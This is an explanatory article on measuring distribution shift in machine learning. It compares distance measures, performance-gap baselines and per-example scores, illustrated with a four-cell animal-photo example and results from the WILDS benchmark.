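# WILDS-style benchmarks and the problem of measuring distribution shift as a matter of degree

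## What distribution shift is, and why its size has no single measure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used or tested on. A model that finds tumours in tissue slides may be trained on slides from three hospitals and then used in a fourth, where the laboratory stains tissue a little differently. A model that identifies animals in photographs may be trained mostly on daytime pictures and then used on pictures taken at night. Accuracy often falls in such cases, sometimes by a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Researchers have built benchmarks (standard datasets with a fixed way of scoring) to measure the drop.

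Most of these benchmarks split their test data into in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different one. WILDS, a widely used collection of datasets, bases this split on information available for every example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) lists three kinds: the location of a wildlife camera, the hospital that a slide came from, and the time of a satellite image. This is convenient, but the OOD label is the same whether two hospitals differ slightly or greatly, even if they differ in stain, scanner and patients all at once. How far the test data lie from the training data is a matter of degree, and the usual ways of measuring it give conflicting results.

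### What can change

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input x and a label y. The training data come from a distribution P, and the test data come from a distribution Q. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on a sample from P. The textbook guarantee for ERM is that, if the sample is large enough, a model with low average loss on it will also have low average loss on new data from P, but this guarantee does not cover data from Q.

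The probability of an input-label pair can be factored as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) or as P(y) P(x|y), and the common names for shifts depend on which factor stays the same. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not, as when winter photographs replace summer ones but a picture of a fox is still labeled "fox". Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, as when an epidemic raises the share of chest scans that show pneumonia but doesn't change how pneumonia looks on a scan. Many authors call a change in P(y|x) itself concept shift. For example, subscribers may now mark as spam the same newsletter they welcomed last year.

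These names carry assumptions that people tend not to check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as the most common mistake in the area. If the epidemic also brings sicker patients to the hospital, pneumonia no longer looks as it did, and the assumption behind a method that relies on label shift no longer holds.

Benchmark builders rarely see the factors directly, so they work with attributes, which are recorded properties of an example such as hospital, year or background colour. Examples that share an attribute value form a domain. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from the training data, whereas in subpopulation shift, the training data contain all the domains but in different proportions, and the score is often the model's performance on its worst domain. An attribute can also have a spurious correlation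 with the label, one that holds in the training data but not in the test data. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model can score well by detecting grass, but this method fails when the test photographs show cows on a beach. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes shifts that introduce new features from shifts that break such correlations.

### When a test set is out-of-distribution

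Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the textbook definition in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Test data are in-distribution (ID) when the training and test distributions are equal, P(x, y) = Q(x, y), and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ. According to Tamang and colleagues, a model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) will perform poorly on OOD data. The definition is exact, but almost any real test set counts as OOD under it, because equality requires every probability to match.

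Even small differences between training and test data can count as distribution shift, as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows. Researchers treat its training and test sets as a random split of one pool. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) ran statistical tests on the two sets and found a shift. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. The sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set, and are more open and better centred in the test set. Comparing them directly gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. MNIST's test set is therefore OOD by the textbook definition, although the paper's check for harm to the classifier found none.

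Their experiment with COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, is harder to reconcile with the claim that ERM performs poorly under distribution shift. The training images showed each object from angles of 0° to 175°, and the test images showed it from 180° to 355°. The tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

A negative result from such a test doesn't establish that two distributions are equal either, because the test may have used too few images to detect a shift. The best method that Rabanser and colleagues tried had a detection rate of zero for small artificial shifts with 10 test images and 54% with 10,000. With the same increase in images, its detection rate for large shifts rose from 32% to 100%.

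Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the textbook definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They worry that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four meanings instead: transformed-distributions, related-distributions, complement-distributions and synthetic-distributions. On a plain reading of the names, blurred copies of the training photographs would be a transformed distribution, slides from another hospital a related one, pictures of everything that the training distribution leaves out a complement, and artificially generated data a synthetic one. A method that copes with blur may be useless in a new hospital, yet under the textbook definition its inventors could report "OOD robustness". Farquhar and Gal also offer a template for stating which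 shifts a piece of work considers. Their four meanings separate kinds of shift but don't measure its size, since two related distributions can be near to each other or far apart.

Other terminology is also unsettled. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports little consensus on a formal definition of OOD. In OOD detection, which tries to flag individual inputs a model was never meant to handle, *COOkeD* (2025) counts a familiar class in unfamiliar lighting as ID and reserves OOD for classes absent from training. A fox at night is therefore OOD under the definition used by Tamang and colleagues but ID under the one in *COOkeD*. The meaning of "semantic shift" varies even more. It refers to a change in P(y|x) in the survey by Tamang and colleagues, the arrival of new classes in *COOkeD*, and a change in some hidden nuisance, instruction or mechanism in *From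 Approximation to Emergence*. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the broad meaning of OOD and warns that the label alone does not determine what changed.

### Two shifts that move the same number of photographs

To illustrate the problem of size, suppose a classifier names the animal in a photograph. Each photograph falls into one of four cells, by time of day and ground: day-grass, day-snow, night-grass or night-snow. The classifier and its accuracy within each cell stay fixed, and only the share of photographs in each cell changes.

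| | Day-grass | Day-snow | Night-grass | Night-snow | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the cell | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| Share in training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 88.75% |
| Share under shift A | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 86.75% |
| Share under shift B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 70.75% |

Both shifts move 0.40 of the probability away from day-grass. Shift A moves it to day-snow, where the classifier is nearly as accurate, so accuracy falls by 0.40 × (0.95 − 0.90), or 2 points. Shift B moves it to night-snow, and accuracy falls by 0.40 × (0.95 − 0.50), or 18 points.

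Suppose a benchmark's builders recorded only the time of day. Daytime photographs make up 90% of the training data and 90% of the data under shift A. There is then no shift in the recorded attribute, although the ground has changed in four photographs out of ten.

### Distances between distributions

The obvious way to measure the size of a shift is to compute a distance between P and Q. Statisticians have defined many such distances, and the table lists the values of some common ones for the two shifts.

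| Measure | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence of test from training | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Squared MMD, kernel that compares exact cells | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Squared MMD, kernel that compares time of day only | 0 | 0.32 |
| Wasserstein, one unit per changed attribute | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Proxy A-distance, both attributes available | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy lost | 2 points | 18 points |

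**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of outcomes. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that must move to turn P into Q. It doesn't depend on where the probability moves, so A and B tie. Some authors, including Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) in *A theory of learning from different domains*, double it, which gives 0.80 for both shifts. Total variation is easy to calculate for four cells but practically impossible for photographs, since two samples will hardly ever contain the same image. Ben-David and colleagues point out that for arbitrary distributions, no finite sample gives an accurate estimate.

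**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i) log [Q(i) / P(i)]

Shift B has the higher KL divergence because it makes a rare cell common, raising night-snow from 0.05 to 0.45, a ratio of nine. The direction of comparison also matters. Exchanging P and Q changes the value for shift A from 0.43 to 0.70. If Q gives any probability to an outcome that has none under P, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite, as the general formula in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Without GPUs* (2025) makes explicit. This is a serious drawback for WILDS-style benchmarks. A hospital absent from training has a training probability of zero, so KL divergence over the attribute "hospital" is infinite for every new hospital, however similar it is to the training hospitals. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smoothed relative, stays finite because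 it compares P and Q each with their average, but here it reaches its maximum for every new hospital and so doesn't distinguish between them either.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two examples are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between the two. The result depends on the choice of k. A kernel that compares only the time of day hides shift A, just as the poorly labelled benchmark did. For images, the choice is usually of a kernel width, which sets how quickly similarity fades as two feature vectors move apart. *Magnitude Distance* (2026) ran a simulation that repeatedly drew 500 points from each of two bell-shaped distributions, and MMD was unstable across kernel widths. Even with a fixed kernel, shifts with the same MMD can differ in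 how easy they are to detect. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) held the MMD constant while varying the pair of distributions, and with samples of 50, some pairs were much easier to tell apart than others.

**Wasserstein distance** measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn P into Q. It multiplies each amount moved by the distance it travels and takes the smallest possible total. The analyst has to choose the distances, because the data don't determine which are right. If changing either attribute counts as a distance of 1, B is twice as large as A. If changing the ground counts as 5 and changing the time counts as 1, A is 2.0 and B is 2.4, so the shifts look almost the same size.

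Another shortcut is to compute the Wasserstein distance one feature at a time and average the results, as Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) did in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* to compare six collections of heart ultrasound images. This takes little compute and avoids the worst of the sampling problem. As they note, it also ignores how features vary together. It therefore misses a shift that changes only the correlations between features. Suppose half the training photographs show grass by day and half show snow by night, while half the test photographs show snow by day and half show grass by night. The two sets have no kind of photograph in common, so total variation is at its maximum of 1. But each set is half day and half snow, so the feature-by-feature average is zero.

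**Proxy A-distance** replaces the formula with an experiment. Mix equal numbers of training and test inputs, train a classifier to tell which set each input came from, and measure its error on inputs that it has not seen. Then

proxy A-distance = 2 (1 − 2 × error)

A classifier that guesses has an error of one half, which gives a distance of 0. Perfect separation gives a distance of 2. In the four-cell example, the lowest possible error is 30% for both shifts, so both have a distance of 0.80. The measure works with unlabelled data of any kind, which explains much of its appeal. But its value depends on the classifier and on the representation space, which is the space of feature vectors that represent the examples.

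Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, a paper of 2006, supply a striking case. They took a program that tags words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained it on financial news, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. The two bodies of text never changed. Only the features did:

| Features | Proxy A-distance | Tagging error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
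| Original word features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Features that behave alike in both kinds of text | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Random projection reduced the distance almost to its lowest value but more than doubled the error, because it blurred the difference between nouns and verbs as well as the difference between finance and medicine. It would be odd to call either 1.796 or 0.211 the true size of the shift from newspapers to medical abstracts.

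The measure also works poorly at both ends of its range. Rabanser and colleagues found that a classifier of this kind detected shift poorly with 100 or fewer test images. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) reports that classifier-based comparisons perform poorly when two distributions overlap heavily, whereas Wasserstein distance still works well. At the other end, the distance reaches its maximum of 2 once a classifier separates two datasets perfectly, and it stays at 2 however much further apart they move. Real datasets can be almost perfectly separable. In the ultrasound study by Elyasi and colleagues, a simple linear classifier scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying which of the six collections an image came from, and 0.95 using only general properties of the whole image.

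### From distance to error

People want a distance mostly because they hope that it will tell them how much accuracy to expect. The best-known theorem that connects the two is in the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier h from a class H of possible classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d̂(U_P, U_Q) + 4 √[ (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ] + λ

The left side is the error on the test distribution. The first term on the right is the error on the training distribution, which ordinary in-distribution (ID) testing estimates.

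The second term is half the HΔH-divergence, a distance defined relative to the class H. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on an unlabelled sample U_P from the training distribution, and at some rate on an unlabelled sample U_Q from the test distribution. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in H. Differences between P and Q on which no pair in H would disagree add nothing to the divergence, so it is never larger than twice the total variation, and it can be estimated from finite samples.

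The square-root term accounts for the error in that estimate. It shrinks with more unlabelled examples from each distribution, a number written as m. It grows with V, the VC dimension, which is a standard measure of how rich the class H is.

The last term is λ, the smallest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in H can reach. It covers what a comparison of inputs cannot reveal. If subscribers come to hate the newsletters they used to love, the inputs are unchanged and every distance over x is zero, but λ is large because no classifier can be right both before and after. Estimating λ requires labels from the test distribution, and the paper notes that with enough of those there would be little need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

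The theorem's bound on test error is very loose. Its simpler version uses doubled total variation as the distance. For the four cells, the training error is 11.25%, the distance is 0.80 and the labelling rule is unchanged, so the test error is at most 91.25% under both shift A and shift B. The true errors are 13.25% for A and 29.25% for B. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates the theorem with total variation undoubled, which lowers the bound to 51.25%, still the same for both shifts.

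The version of the bound that uses the HΔH-divergence also includes a square-root term for sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, with up to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type and a linear classifier whose VC dimension was 1,601. For δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type. They acknowledge that they have far too little data for meaningful numbers. They do claim that the theorem has the right shape, and they have some evidence for it. A proxy distance between product types correlated well with the loss from training on one type and testing on another.

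That correlation does not hold everywhere. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text, trained on ChatGPT's output, on the output of other language models. The distance between a model's text and ChatGPT's correlated negatively with the detectors' loss of performance, whether measured by KL divergence, Wasserstein distance or a third, closely related measure. Elyasi and colleagues found that the most informative of their five distances depended on the features they used, and they warn against treating separability as harm. Their comparison covers only 15 pairs of datasets, too few to pick the best distance with confidence. These findings are consistent with the theorem, which sets only an upper limit on the error, so a large distance may add no error, as with the objects photographed from behind.

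### Loss of performance

Another approach is to measure a shift by how much it increases a model's loss, rather than by the distance between the distributions. Jeon and colleagues define distribution shift through the gap ΔR(f) = R_Q(f) − R_P(f), where R is the expected loss of a model f, and count a large gap as a substantial shift. By this measure, shift B is nine times as large as shift A, and the leaning sixes in MNIST are a negligible shift. This gap is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to use a model in a new hospital.

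The accuracy gap, however, depends on the model as well as the shift. Another classifier might often misclassify photographs with glare from sunlit snow, so that its accuracy is 0.95 on day-grass, 0.55 on day-snow and 0.90 on night-snow. Shift A lowers this classifier's accuracy by 16 points and shift B lowers it by 2, which reverses the earlier order although the photographs are the same. The benchmark that records only the time of day would now show a 16-point fall and no recorded shift to explain it. The gap can also be negative if the test data happen to be easier, and it would be strange to say that a shift has a negative size.

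The drop in performance also depends on which collection is used for training and which for testing. In the ultrasound study, the task was to outline the heart's left ventricle, and the score was Dice, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. A model trained on the CAMUS collection scored 0.935 on CAMUS and 0.514 on a collection called EchoNet-Dynamic. A model trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.931 on EchoNet-Dynamic and 0.789 on CAMUS. The drop is 0.42 one way and 0.14 the other, so no symmetric distance between the two collections can equal both. Image preparation mattered as much. When Elyasi and colleagues cropped every image to the fan-shaped area that the ultrasound beam covers and scaled it to a common size, the score for one transfer rose from 0.296 to 0.777. The patients and machines were the same, so much of the apparent shift between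 hospitals came from how the images were framed.

The performance gap, an ID baseline minus the OOD score, also depends on the choice of baseline. The baseline may come from the old hospitals or from a model trained in the new one, and the two can give quite different gaps. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the test distribution, which are often unavailable. As a partial remedy, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish training data from test data, labeling only the test examples it most confidently assigns to the test set, and checking the original model on those. In their experiments, this required a hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than labeling the full sample.

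### Distance of each test example from the training data

Distances between distributions and losses of performance each give one number for a whole test set. A third approach, already used in OOD detection, gives each test example its own number. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which a detector computes a score for a single input and classifies the input as OOD if the score falls below a threshold. Without the threshold, the scores form a scale. A common score is the distance, in some representation space, from the test example to its nearest neighbours in the training data.

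Such a score measures whether the training data cover an example, and it can miss a change of proportions completely. Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs in the four-cell proportions, and distance is the number of attributes on which two photographs differ. Every test photograph under shift A or shift B has an exact match in training, so the distance to the nearest neighbour is always zero. But only 50 training photographs show snow at night and only 50 show grass at night, so the distance to the hundredth neighbour is one for every night photograph. The average distance to the hundredth neighbour is then 0.10 for fresh training-like data, 0.10 under shift A and 0.50 under shift B. With 10,000 training photographs it would be zero in all three cases, so the result depends on both the choice of neighbour and the size of the training set.

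In spaces with many dimensions, probability density is an unreliable guide to where training examples are scarce, because a region can have high density and still contain almost no examples. The density of a bell-shaped distribution, for instance, is highest in the middle, yet nearly all samples from it lie in a thin shell some distance from the centre.

Using a representation space has a deeper problem, at least when the space comes from a classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that we shouldn't expect a classifier trained only on the ID classes to identify OOD inputs. Training on cats and dogs produces features that separate cats from dogs, and a picture of something else entirely can have the same features as a cat. Another version of the paper, *Position*, says that feature-based methods conflate being far away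 in feature space with being OOD. The paper finds that larger models and more data do not fix this, because the features are learned for telling cats from dogs rather than for telling whether an input is OOD.

Closeness to the training data has, however, predicted harm fairly well in the one test where Elyasi and colleagues compared it with many other measures. They built a model to forecast how far the Dice score would drop on each image, using well over a hundred measurements of the images and datasets. Scrambling the measure based on nearest neighbours in the training collection worsened the forecast more than scrambling any other, including measures of texture, brightness and heart position. The forecasting model explained about 61% of the variation in the drop for pairs of collections it had not seen, and 48% when the whole training collection was new to it.

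## WILDS: shifts defined by hospital, camera, country and user

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) made hospitals, cameras and years standard examples of distribution shift. It contains ten datasets from fields where practitioners already had trouble with new places and new users, each with a fixed data split and scoring metric. Many earlier benchmarks used artificial shifts, such as recolouring handwritten digits or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. These are easy to analyse, but a model that copes with them may still fail in a new hospital. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

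| Dataset | Task | Domain | Number of domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Camera | 323 | 203,029 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour tissue in a slide | Hospital | 5 | 455,954 |
| RxRx1 | Tell which genetic treatment some cells received | Laboratory batch | 51 | 125,510 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's results in 128 laboratory tests | Scaffold (a group of molecules with similar structure) | 120,084 | 437,929 |
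| GlobalWheat | Locate the heads of wheat in a field | Photo session (one place, time and sensor) | 47 | 6,515 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Identity mentioned, toxic or not | 16 | 448,000 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from a satellite image | Year and world region | 16 × 5 | 523,846 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from a satellite image | Country, urban or rural | 23 × 2 | 19,669 |
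| Amazon | Predict the stars that go with a review | Reviewer | 2,586 | 539,502 |
| Py150 | Complete a line of Python code | Code repository | 8,421 | 150,000 |

The word "domain" refers to very different things across WILDS datasets. A hospital in Camelyon17 contributes about 90,000 images on average, while each test scaffold in OGB-MolPCBA contains a single molecule. In CivilComments, the domains overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

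### Training and test data as mixtures of domains

In WILDS every example has an input x, a label y and a domain d. Each domain has its own distribution P_d, which never changes. The training distribution is a weighted mixture of domains, and the test distribution is a mixture with different weights:

P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d

P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d

Any difference between training and test therefore has to come from the weights q. If a hospital replaces its scanner, scans from the new one have to count as a new domain in this formalism.

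A task is called domain generalization if every test domain has a training weight of zero, and subpopulation shift if they all have training weights above zero. Domain generalization is usually scored by average performance over the test data, and subpopulation shift by performance on the worst domain.

A domain's weight in the training set can take any value from 0 to 1, but the name of the shift depends only on whether that weight is exactly zero. Suppose a training set has 300,000 slide images and all the test images come from one hospital. The table shows what happens as that hospital's share of the training set grows. Both distances are computed on the attribute "hospital" alone.

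| Training images from the test hospital | Share | Name of the task | Total variation | KL divergence of test from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Domain generalization | 1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.0003% | Subpopulation shift | 0.999997 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 0.1% | Subpopulation shift | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 30,000 | 10% | Subpopulation shift | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 300,000 | 100% | No shift | 0 | 0 |

Going from no images to 300 changes the name of the task but lowers total variation by only a thousandth. KL divergence falls from infinity to a finite number, but it would do so with even a single image, which would hardly help any model. The change of score also makes no difference here, because with one test hospital the average and worst results are the same.

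Camelyon17 provides a real example of a case between the two categories. Its images are small patches cut from slides of lymph nodes, and the model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, a fourth is used to choose the model's settings, and the fifth is used for testing. In one experiment, Koh and colleagues moved a single slide from the fifth hospital into the training set. The slide held roughly 5,100 patches, about 6% of the test set and 1.7% of the enlarged training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

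By the definitions, adding that one slide changed the problem from domain generalization to subpopulation shift. It also recovered about 12 points of accuracy, although the exact figure is uncertain because accuracy varied a lot between random seeds (the standard deviation was 6.3 points without the slide and 9.8 with it). The experiment covers only this one amount. Testing amounts from 0 to, say, 10,000 patches would show whether the benefit appears suddenly or gradually, which would be more informative about the shift than either name.

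Koh and colleagues concede that the two categories can't always be separated cleanly. Their example is a test domain that appears very rarely in the training data.

### FMoW, where two shifts combine

Four of the datasets (FMoW, PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150) are hybrids. In FMoW, the most instructive of them, the model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, so the model is tested on years it hasn't seen. All five regions appear in both periods, but Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the rest. The official score is accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate.

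| Accuracy (%) | Asia | Europe | Africa | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New locations, 2002–2013 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 69.9 |
| New locations, 2016–2018 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 59.1 |

Accuracy in Africa more than halves over time, but a researcher who tested only for regional differences or only for the passage of time would miss this. On images from the training years, accuracy in Africa is among the highest of any region. Average accuracy across regions falls over time from 59.7% to 53.0%, which is unwelcome but not alarming.

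The cause of the fall isn't clear. African images show a different mix of land uses from the others, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes, so Koh and colleagues suspect that label shift explains part of it. A shortage of training images can't fully explain it, because Oceania also has few images and remains the best region in both periods. They also looked at a satellite sensor introduced in 2014, and found a gradual decline over the years instead of a sudden drop when the sensor arrived.

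Combining shifts doesn't always reduce accuracy further. In the Amazon dataset, the accuracy gap between typical reviewers and those the model handles poorly is about the same whether or not the reviewers appeared in the training data.

### Choosing the in-distribution baseline

Koh and colleagues call the choice of in-distribution baseline the crux of measuring how much a shift affects performance. The common practice is to train a model on the training distribution P, then compare its accuracy on fresh data from P with its accuracy on the test distribution Q. They object that this comparison mixes two effects, because Q differs from the training distribution and may also be harder.

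The WILDS paper gives the example of GlobalWheat, which has training images from Europe and test images from North America and Australia. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the test fields are denser, accuracy there will be lower even for a model trained on images of those fields, so the shift would not explain all of the difference.

A little notation makes the problem plain. Write A(S → T) for the accuracy of a model trained on S and tested on T. The common gap then splits into two parts:

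A(P → P) − A(P → Q) = [A(P → P) − A(Q → Q)] + [A(Q → Q) − A(P → Q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two places. The second is the performance the model loses by training in the wrong place, which is the quantity of interest. Isolating this loss requires a baseline tested on Q, so "in-distribution" here refers to the test distribution rather than the training distribution, as it usually would.

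In practice there is rarely enough labelled data from Q to do this properly. Koh and colleagues describe five possible baselines:

| Baseline | Training data | Test data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Q | Q | Needs a full-sized labelled training set from Q |
| Mixed-to-test | P and some of Q | Q | One model must fit both, so the baseline may be too low |
| Train-to-train | P | P | Ignores differences in difficulty |
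| Average | P | All groups together | Ignores differences in difficulty between groups |
| Random split | P and Q shuffled together | P and Q shuffled together | Ignores differences in difficulty |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but none of the ten datasets has enough data for it. Mixed-to-test is the practical substitute, and it usually replaces part of the training set with examples from Q so that the total stays the same. It also helps with diagnosis, because if no model can do well on P and Q together, the problem is the model or the features, and better training for robustness is unlikely to help.

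The train-to-train comparison requires only one trained model, which is used for both scores. It is also reasonable when there are many domains and they are assigned at random. iWildCam randomly divides 323 cameras, and Py150 randomly divides thousands of code repositories, so their test domains should be about as difficult as their training domains. We can't assume the same of a dataset with only five hospitals.

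For subpopulation shifts, WILDS uses the average baseline, which compares a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the worst group. For OGB-MolPCBA, it uses a random split because each test scaffold has only one molecule, which leaves none to move into the training set.

### The gaps, and how they change with the baseline

The next table gives the official results for models with standard training (ERM). The last column shows the gap under a different baseline, for the datasets where Koh and colleagues report the necessary scores. Some of these baselines use a slightly smaller test set.

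| Dataset | Score | Official baseline | ID | OOD | Gap | Gap with another baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 11.9 (mixed-to-test) |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 6.0 (train-to-train) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | |
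| GlobalWheat | Accuracy, averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | 25.9 (train-to-train) |
| CivilComments | Accuracy, worst group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | |
| FMoW | Accuracy, worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 26.0 (train-to-train) |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.12 (train-to-train) |
| Amazon | Accuracy, reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 | 3.5 (train-to-train) |
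| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | |

Every gap is positive, and most are large. But the "Gap" column is not a valid ranking of the ten shifts, because the metrics and the baselines both differ from row to row.

In GlobalWheat, the train-to-train gap is 25.9 points and the mixed-to-test gap is 13.7, so by this estimate nearly half of the larger gap comes from the test fields being harder. In RxRx1, the train-to-train gap understates the shift, because the train-to-train test set happens to contain slightly more of a rare cell type on which the model does poorly, which lowers the baseline.

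The measured gap on Camelyon17 ranges from about 12 to about 33 points, even though the hospitals are the same. The official gap is 22.9. The experiment with the extra slide gives 11.9, which Koh and colleagues think is probably too low because one slide is a small sample of a hospital. They normally pick the model settings that work best on the fourth hospital. If they pick by held-out patches from the training hospitals instead, the ID score rises to 98.7%, the OOD score falls to 65.8%, and the gap becomes 32.9.

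The measured drop on FMoW has an even wider range. Average accuracy falls by 6.7 points between the two periods, and worst-region accuracy falls by 16.3 or 26.0, depending on the baseline. The 26.0 figure is odd because it subtracts accuracy in Africa, the worst region in the later period, from accuracy in Europe, the worst region in the earlier one. Accuracy in Africa alone falls by 36.8 points.

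Amazon's official gap of 18.1 points comes mostly from differences between reviewers and has little to do with their being new to the model. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile is 57.3% when the model has trained on that group of reviewers and 53.8% when it has not. Chance accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points. Each reviewer has only 75 test reviews, and Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile would be 65.4%, because some reviewers would draw more of the errors by chance.

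CivilComments may not contain a shift at all. Articles were assigned at random, along with their comments, to the training and test sets, so the two sets have about the same composition. The shift exists only in the scoring, which treats the worst group as the whole test distribution. Koh and colleagues had too few comments to train a separate model for each group, and they acknowledge that people may disagree more about comments that mention certain identities.

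The size of the gap also depends on the metric. iWildCam uses macro F1, which averages over species and gives rare ones the same weight as common ones. Macro F1 falls by 16.0 points on new cameras, while accuracy falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photographs contain no animal, and these count heavily towards accuracy. Macro F1 is clearly the better choice for a conservationist interested in rare species, but it makes the same change of cameras look like a bigger shift.

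### Differences among domains with the same label

All the test domains in a dataset are labelled "OOD", but models do much worse on some than on others. Camelyon17 has two hospitals outside the training set. ERM models scored 84.9% on the fourth hospital and 70.3% on the fifth, compared with 93.2% on the training hospitals. The comparison is slightly unfair because Koh and colleagues also used the fourth hospital to choose the models' settings. They chose the fifth as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. If they had swapped the two, the official gap might have been far smaller.

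GlobalWheat has enough test sessions to show how much the gap varies. Against the mixed-to-test baseline, the gap is 1.2 points for a session in Saskatoon, Canada, and 31.0 points for one in Maricopa, in the United States. The Maricopa photographs are hard for any model because they have strong contrast and leaves hide many of the wheat heads. The baseline already accounts for this difficulty, so the 31-point loss is in addition to it.

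WILDS also provides domain labels for training, so that methods could try to learn what stays constant across domains. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods. CORAL pushes the features of different domains towards the same means and covariances, IRM penalizes features for which each domain would need its own classifier, and Group DRO concentrates on the domain with the highest loss. On Camelyon17, ERM scored 70.3% and the three methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%. On the other datasets, they mostly did no better than ERM, and often did worse.

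The exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Identity labels contributed little to this gain, since giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, without any identity information, achieved 69.2% accuracy on the worst group.

### Selection by loss of performance

WILDS includes only datasets on which models performed substantially worse under the shift. Koh and colleagues also examined several datasets that they left out, and the results on these are as informative as those on the ten in the benchmark.

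The clearest case is BDD100K, a set of photographs taken from cars. The task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, appear in each picture. A model trained on pictures from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Another model, trained on a mixture of daytime and non-daytime pictures, scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on non-daytime pictures alone, so its accuracy rose under the shift. Both shifts are obvious, yet neither lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Earlier studies of the same collection did find losses at night when the task was to draw a box around each object or trace its outline. Those tasks require a model to find where a car ends, which can be hard in the dark even when the tail lights are visible.

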